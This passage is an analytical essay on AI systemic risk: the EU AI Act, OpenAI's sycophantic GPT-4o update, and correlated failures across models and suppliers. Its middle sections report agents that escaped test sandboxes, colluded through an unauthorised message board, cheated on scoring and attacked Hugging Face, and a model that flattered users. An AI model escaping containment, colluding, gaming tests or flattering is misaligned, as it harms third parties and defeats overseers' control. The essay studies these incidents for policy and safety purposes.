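Customers also find it hard to detect certain faults, such as hidden triggers planted in the training data, which the developer has a better chance of finding. CSET notes another advantage of rules for models, which is that changes developers make for the EU may reach users everywhere, because training costs so much that developers are unlikely to build a separate version for Europe.

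### The argument from context

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a malicious link. The email itself may be harmless. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as a genuine email from a colleague would. The malicious content is on the linked website, which is never shown to the model.

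Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, and the wording doesn't reveal which one. A model that refuses them all turns away 999 honest users to stop one fraudster, who can still write the email by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, such as filters that scan incoming email and block known malicious websites. These filters work regardless of who wrote the message.

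Their title is broader than their argument. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its reasoning applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They accept that studying models makes sense when the risk is that people will rely on flawed medical or legal advice. They also want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

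Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website, was more concerned about accidents. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), which comments on the first draft of the code, argues that systemic harm will probably come mainly from immature or inappropriate commercial deployment at great scale. For instance, a public agency might use a chatbot to summarise people's histories and assign unemployment benefits, and wrongly refuse many claimants. The company thought the draft gave too much attention to remote hazards that large developers had chosen to study, such as loss of control, which it called "a speculative notion".

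Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it hosts other developers' models and many smaller developers would struggle with the cost of the rules. Its distinction still matters, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon does not measure how often the model would misread a benefits claim.

### Must a risky model be an advanced one?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also object to the Act's focus, although they don't place all the risk in deployment. They describe four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

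- *Single model*: many sectors adopt the same model, so its bias reaches hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- *Several models*: models with similar data or designs fail at the same time, for example by making a market fall faster.
- *Model and platform*: a social network or search engine spreads a model's output. Their example is Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X.
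- *Model and institution*: a police force, bank or government builds a model into its decisions. Software that predicts crime can repeat past bias by sending officers to the same districts.

Deployment contributes to the risk at every level, since even a single model poses a systemic risk only if many organisations adopt it. At each level, the risk can also come from models that are not among the most advanced.

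Hacker and colleagues object mainly that the EU AI Act limits systemic risk to risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If "specific" means that older models must not pose that type of risk at all, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also support cyberattacks and disinformation. If it means only that advanced models must have the relevant capability, even ordinary text generation and hallucination might qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broad reading, but they conclude that the law most plausibly requires harm to be significantly more likely or more severe with the most advanced models.

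On this reading, it is hard to call hallucination a risk specific to advanced models, because newer models tend to hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and co-authors that put the rate at 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the older model one question and 10,000 people each ask the newer one. At those rates, the older model would produce 400 faulty answers and the newer one 2,900, so the better model would do more harm because more people use it. Hacker and colleagues suggest that hallucination could still fit this reading, because advanced models may make their errors more convincing.

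A model can also lose its classification when better ones appear, even if the model and its uses haven't changed. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem because it covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating two decisions that the AI Act combines. Lawmakers would first define systemic risk without referring to how advanced a model is. They could then, for administrative reasons, limit the strictest duties to certain developers, perhaps with a computing threshold. They use "systemic" broadly enough to include environmental damage, but their objection also holds in the narrower financial sense. If every bank used the same small, faulty credit model, lending could suffer badly even though training the model took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

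### The best reply on each side

Defenders of the Act can reply that it already regulates many uses separately. Its rules for high-risk systems cover areas such as employment, essential services and critical infrastructure, whatever the size of the model. The computing threshold is then needed only to identify models whose capabilities could cause widespread harm, before anyone chooses a use for them. Hacker and colleagues answer that many ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk categories, so their hallucinations may escape both sets of rules.

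Those who emphasise deployment can reply that developers can't foresee everything their customers will do. A company may judge a model acceptable as a writing assistant, and a customer may then let it move money. A risk tier based on the model's capabilities would be the same for both uses. External controls can also stop harm from a flaw that the developer's tests missed. A spending limit, for example, works whether the model makes a mistake or follows instructions planted in an invoice.

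Two incidents involving OpenAI's models give some reason to doubt both replies. One can apply the test for separating layers to each incident by considering what would have happened with another model or another deployment.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model was too quick to please people, including by endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

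OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to post-training. The company had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how changing the weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9.

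| Weight on main signal / user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With the first weighting, training favours honesty. With the second it favours flattery, although no one has changed how either signal scores an answer.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

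OpenAI's repair came close to an experiment on both explanations. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly, but left the model's weights unchanged. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which gave more balanced answers within the same product. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of how much each step helped, but it treated the new prompt as a temporary measure until the old model was restored.

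A computing threshold would not have distinguished the harmful version from the one before it. The important change was in how the model tended to behave, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had become much more capable. This case supports testing models before release, but gives little support for testing capabilities alone. A slower release would have exposed fewer people but might not have revealed the flaw, since the users in OpenAI's small trial had mostly approved of the update.

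The old version may also have been sycophantic. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI could have avoided the April flaw, because it already had a better version, but a milder tendency to please users seems to persist in practice.

### Agents that broke out of a test

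In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environments, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

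Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were meant to work independently, but they used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work.

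The way OpenAI trained the model is part of the explanation. Attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and training then reinforced that behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks the communication arose because it had deliberately trained agents to work together.

The test conditions contributed too. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some tasks may also have had no solution. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means kept trying, and some took greater and greater risks. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that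 they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so they continued the attack. The program did not check this, so continuing did not raise their scores.

People also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

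### Would another model or another test have prevented it?

A different model might have prevented the breach, but switching to another OpenAI model might not have. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, joined in and copied some private test data. A much weaker model would probably have lacked the skill to do this. A model trained to stop when a task seemed impossible could have had the skill without using it this way.

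Models from other developers might have done something similar. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated AI company, models from all six developers sometimes interfered with an experiment without permission. A simulation is weaker evidence than a real attack, though, and this was a different kind of misconduct.

The same model in another deployment might also have done much less harm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is the company's judgement, made afterwards, and detection limits harm only if someone responds in time. A test environment with no route to the internet would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face however they behaved.

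The number of agents mattered as well. Suppose each agent, working independently, had only a 0.5% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 would find it is:

1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

When agents share a message board, one agent's successful escape is enough for all of them. Yet a developer that tested a single agent 20 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no escape. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the safety of one copy of a model is a poor guide to the safety of a large group of connected copies.

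The incident weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from context. In their example, a fraudster succeeds because the model can't see what the email is for. Here, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. It had the relevant information, so the fault lay partly in the behaviour it had learned in training. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious.

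The incident also shows a problem with acting before release. A realistic test of a dangerous capability is itself a deployment, and in this case the test caused the harm. OpenAI ran these tests to learn what its models could do and choose suitable safeguards, as a cautious regulator would want. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended testing for early warning that AI could automate complex cyberattacks.

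The AI Act might not have covered the main model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI had no plans to sell this one. The code of practice calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but only for models the Act covers. A model that never leaves the company can apparently fall outside the Act even if it has every capability the Act is meant to address.

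CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) failed as much as security did. OpenAI's planned changes therefore include isolating test environments better and monitoring agents more closely, as well as changing how it trains models.

How much each cause contributed remains uncertain. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had first appeared in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent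 investigations into questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced such misconduct. Answering that would require access to the training records and, ideally, rerunning the same tests with a model trained differently.

### An outage without an AI model

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. Many organisations depended on the same program, which had deep access to their computers, and they received the update at almost the same time. Neither an AI model nor an attack on the software caused the crash.

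Hugging Face cited this outage in its comments as the kind of harm the code should address, because faulty AI-written software could cause another. The comparison supports the view that wide, simultaneous deployment can turn an ordinary mistake into a systemic failure. If a supplier sends an update to 1% of machines and waits for problems to appear, the other 99% can avoid the crash. The same precaution works equally well for a new version of a language model if the problem shows up quickly, but sycophancy is harder to notice than a computer that won't start.

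The comparison is limited because a faulty update stays on the machines that receive it, while OpenAI's agents reached systems nobody had meant to connect them to. "Deployment" normally refers to people's decisions about what a model may access, but a sufficiently capable agent can change that access itself. Its capability then partly determines how far the deployment extends, and a safeguard outside the model must withstand the model's attempts to get around it.

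### Systemic failures or warnings?

CrowdStrike's outage came much closer to systemic failure than either of the AI incidents. It interrupted services in many sectors at once, and organisations that depended on the same software could not easily help one another. Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk show how the two AI incidents fell short:

| Criterion | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach |
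|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Potentially very wide, though nobody has measured the harm | Mainly two companies' systems |
| Collective harm beyond the harm to individuals | None documented | Possible loss of trust in a shared platform |
| Difficulty of reversal | OpenAI restored the old model within days, but users' decisions may have lasted | Companies can block access, but can't be sure of recovering copied data |
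| Spread through connections | None documented between users | From agent to agent, and from one company's systems to another's |

The GPT-4o update reached a very large number of people, but it did not stop any essential service from working. It could have been more dangerous if many users had asked about the same urgent decision. During a banking panic, for example, a chatbot that agreed with every frightened customer could encourage many people to withdraw their money. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had done so, that would have been 500,000 people, enough to threaten a bank if they all banked there. The flaw would come from training, but its systemic effect would depend on how many people used the same model at the same time.

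The Hugging Face breach affected far fewer organisations, but the harm could have spread further because many developers download models and data from the site. An intruder who altered a popular model there could pass a fault to every firm that built on it. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained limited private data and that the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

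OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", as does one of the independent investigators in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The term fits as a warning about agents that can act together and extend their own access. The incident does not show that rival companies' models would all do this at once. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Whether they would fail together depends on how similarly their developers train them and how many important systems they can reach.

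## Can different designs or a mix of suppliers reduce the shared risk?

People can choose to avoid a shared failure if a mix of suppliers or a different design removes it. Twenty hospitals could split among four models, five to each. A blind spot found in only one model would then affect five hospitals at once instead of twenty, although the average patient would be no safer. Alternatively, each hospital could run three models and follow the majority answer, which costs more but can also correct individual errors.

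### Separately written programs

Long before language models existed, engineers tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-launch program without contacting one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused the majority of the shared failures.

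In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model had to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs. The researchers ran these 48 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

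Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. This comparison understates how alike the programs were, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from chance overlaps between the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, and the others. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected by chance.

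Changing the programming language or the agent system did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 55% of pairs from different agent systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while groups of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

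Independent failures would have made voting far more effective. If three programs each fail on 387 inputs per million, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about:

3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.00000045

That is 0.45 failures per million inputs, so the observed average is nearly 300 times as high.

One group of programs explains almost all of the gap. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Sixteen programs with identical failures would account for 120 of these pairs, and two other programs for the last. The remaining results fit if two more programs failed on the same 419 inputs as the sixteen, and on others as well. Any group of three containing at least two of these 18 programs would then fail on those inputs, and there are 5,406 such groups. The separate identical pair would cause another 46 groups to fail, bringing the total to 5,452,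 the number that actually failed.

A program picked at random therefore has a 37.5% chance of failing on those 419 inputs, and a random group of three has a 31% chance. Voting hardly reduced the shared failure. It mainly removed failures unique to one program, especially the worst one. Without that program, single programs would average 173 failures and groups of three about 123, a reduction of 29% instead of two thirds.

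This is why a mix of suppliers can improve reliability even if changing provider does little to reduce correlation, as Ross and colleagues found with their seven models. A vote corrects mistakes that one member makes alone but keeps those that most members share. If 60% of the programs had contained the shared flaw, about 65% of groups of three would have failed because of it, so voting would have made this failure more likely.

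*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a second repetition that supports the same conclusion, a study by Nogueira and co-authors covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or prompt. Neither repetition had been peer reviewed when Ghanem wrote.

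### A hard problem or an unclear specification?

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Difficulty and ambiguity need different remedies, since a clearer specification won't help a programmer who understands the question but gets the mathematics wrong.

The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, which many versions shared, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

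The specification was ambiguous about a different condition, which allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a threshold. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave different results under the specification's rounding rule. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method, and the reference program used the other. Rewording the condition would remove this disagreement without changing the models.

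Human programmers also had trouble with geometry in 1986, so the shared mistake may come partly from the difficulty of the task. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the models' overlapping training data could also have contributed. Either way, the mistake was avoidable, since more than half of the accepted programs never failed, including all 11 that Codex wrote. A single test with a very flat triangle could have exposed the error if someone had thought to write one. The study covers only one task, and each model wrote one program per language, so another run might produce different totals.

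### AI systems that check one another

Developers often have one model write code and another review it. Ghanem describes the risk with a formula that goes back to work on human programmers. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a flaw on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses that flaw. Then, across all tasks:

chance that a flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

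The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder makes a flaw on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The checker misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones, an average of 30%. Flaws then escape on 4.6% of tasks, compared with the 3% you would get by multiplying the averages.

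Ghanem proposes measuring this for each pair of builder and checker. Testers would compare how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from another source. In the example, the checker misses 46% of the builder's flaws and 30% of flaws planted evenly across the tasks, a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. The planted flaws have to be realistic. If they are easier to spot than real ones, the ratio will be high even for a builder and checker that have nothing in common.

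Ghanem also lists what two AI systems can share, and argues that a change of vendor deals with little of it.

| What the builder and checker may share | Does a different vendor change it? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Usually not, because vendors use overlapping public text |
| Base model or ancestor | Partly |
| Training procedure and tests | Yes |
| Surrounding software and prompts | Not by itself |
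| Method of checking (a learned model, fixed rules or a proof) | Not by itself |
| The standard that the checker applies | Not by itself |

Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that models from similar sources will fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software. Researchers have measured shared failures only for pairs of programs or models, not across all three roles.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agreement among AI agents may reflect a shared error, and recommends treating unanimous answers to ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign. Suppose three checkers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, only about one unanimous answer in 700 is wrong. If half of each checker's errors come from a flaw that all three share, about one in 17 is wrong. Unanimity is still evidence that an answer is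 right, but much weaker than it would be if the errors were independent. A firm that investigates only disagreements will never find the shared flaw, so it should also check a random sample of unanimous answers.

### Checks of a different kind

Software can be checked without a language model. Some programs search code for known types of error, and others feed software random inputs until it crashes. Mathematicians and engineers can also prove that a program meets its specification, as they did for seL4, the core of an operating system. These methods aren't trained on web text, so for the faults they cover, they don't share a language model's blind spots.

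Their coverage is limited. Random inputs may reveal a crash but not a rule that lets the wrong employee open a medical file, and a proof can't show that the specification itself is right. Ghanem therefore wants people to keep authority over the specification, responsibility for the system and the power to stop it, without having to approve every action.

People provide an independent check only if the process keeps their judgement independent of the AI. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and co-authors in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. In another study, by Buçinca and co-authors, people over-relied on AI less often when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. A triage nurse could likewise rank a patient before seeing the software's ranking, though this would take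 time that a crowded emergency department may not have.

### Auditing many models at once

A correlation audit gives the same test cases to many systems and looks for failures that coincide. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), published by the small outlet Future Shock, reports such an audit. On 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure, which adjusts for accuracy. After Zinner also adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. Most of the shared failures were therefore consistent with some questions being hard for every model.

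That result offers limited reassurance because adjustments of this type normally estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. A misconception that every model had learned would therefore make the question look hard.

The audit found almost no match between groups of models that failed alike and the companies that made them, with a score of 0.012 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In a newer panel of ten systems, models from different families still had a small positive correlation after the adjustment. Seriously conflicting instructions made joint failure about four times as common. Zinner does not claim that such conflicts are frequent in real use.

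A group's average failure rate can stay almost the same while its members fail together more often. Zinner (2026) gave eight systems damaged records to repair in a follow-up study, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*. The average failure rate was 59.2% when the systems received separately damaged versions of a record and 59.9% when they all received the same version, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study is not peer reviewed and did not meet its preset standard of success.

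### Making models differ on purpose

Ghanem notes, citing 1989 work by Littlewood and Miller, that deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than independent ones. Suppose half of all tasks involve geometry and half involve logic. One model fails on 18% of the geometry tasks and 2% of the logic tasks, and the other does the reverse, so each fails on 10% overall. If their failures are independent within each type of task, they fail together on 0.36% of tasks, compared with 1% if failures were independent across all tasks. If both were weak at geometry, the figure would be 1.64%.

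To get this benefit, developers would need to train models with different weaknesses while keeping each one accurate. There is no established way to do this yet for leading language models. Prompting methods such as Verbalized Sampling can recover more varied answers from one model, but this doesn't help when all the answers are wrong. Changing a model's design can also reduce particular shared weaknesses. Designs that separate instructions from data do this, though some of them lost accuracy.

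### What financial supervisors ask for

Supervisors have mostly focused on whether services can continue when a supplier fails. As Shelby explains, UK financial firms must identify their important services and set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable. They must also map what each service depends on and show that they could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, similarly requires firms to test their systems, report incidents and manage the risk from outside technology suppliers. Both sets of rules apply to AI as they do to other technology.

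These duties can help regardless of what caused the failure. A bank that can process loans by hand for a week is safer both when its AI supplier has an outage and when its model starts making bad decisions. But someone has to notice the bad decisions. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they count the service as failed.

No single firm can see how many others depend on its supplier, so a supervisor has to combine the firms' supplier maps. Even a combined map would not show which separate models make the same mistakes. To find those, supervisors would need something like a correlation audit of the banks' systems.

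### Why insurers care

Insurance depends on losses being spread out. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. Claims average $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If one shared flaw causes every error, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

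In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration risk, where firms depend on the same supplier, from correlation risk, where different systems fail in similar ways. It recommends that firms map the models, data and infrastructure behind their AI products. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) adds that a correlated fault may show up only as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at otherwise unconnected firms. An insurer with customers in many industries might be among the first to notice the pattern.

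Zurich's study concludes that using several providers gives firms a false sense of security, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. The study is evidence of what insurers worry about rather than of how similar AI systems are, because it is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter notes that it doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

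Another large insurer, Swiss Re, recommends diversifying suppliers in a September 2026 report by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, according to El Español's *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos* (2026). This is compatible with the first insurer's seemingly opposite advice, because a second supplier can protect a firm from an outage at the first but not from a mistake that both suppliers' models make. The Swiss Re report also recognises common dependencies. In Swiss Re's *AI and supply chains open new pathways to systemic stress* (2026), the economist Jón Daníelsson warns that institutions using similar models could turn a containable shock into a systemic one before anyone has time to respond.

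Insurers may respond by limiting what they cover. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a paper by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen. Eling finds that failures affecting many organisations at once are much harder to insure than ordinary operating errors. He recommends narrow policies with conservative limits, prices based on scenarios, and checks on how customers test and supervise their models. Such checks could encourage safer use, but narrow policies would leave firms or governments to bear the largest shared losses.

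### Who pays for variety?

The first drawback of variety is lower accuracy, because a varied group may have to include weaker models. Suppose the best model is wrong on 5% of cases and joins two others in a majority vote, with all errors independent. If the other two are each wrong on 10% of cases, the group is wrong on about 1.9%. If they are each wrong on 20%, the group is wrong on 5.6%, worse than the best model alone. Shared errors would further reduce any benefit from voting. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms gained more from accurate models than from varied ones. Gradient Institute also expects that diversity may require accepting less consistency or efficiency from individual agents.

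Using more suppliers can also increase the risk of a data breach. If each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach and the breaches are independent, a firm that sends the same records to five suppliers has nearly a 5% chance each year that at least one will leak them. If five firms each use a different supplier instead of sharing one, breaches are more frequent across the group but each affects fewer people. Firms also have to test every supplier's updates, and small organisations may not have the staff to do so.

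A buyer that chooses a different model for the sake of variety receives only part of the benefit. A hospital that chooses a slightly less accurate model because its neighbours all use the best one will make a few more mistakes. In return, it may be able to take its neighbours' patients when their model fails, but this mostly benefits those patients and hospitals. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of two firms, each buyer can sensibly choose the shared tool even when the group would do better with a mixture. The regional health authority is better placed to decide, because it pays for overcrowded intensive care wherever the patients live. It could compensate some hospitals for using another model, once tests confirm that the two models misrank different patients.
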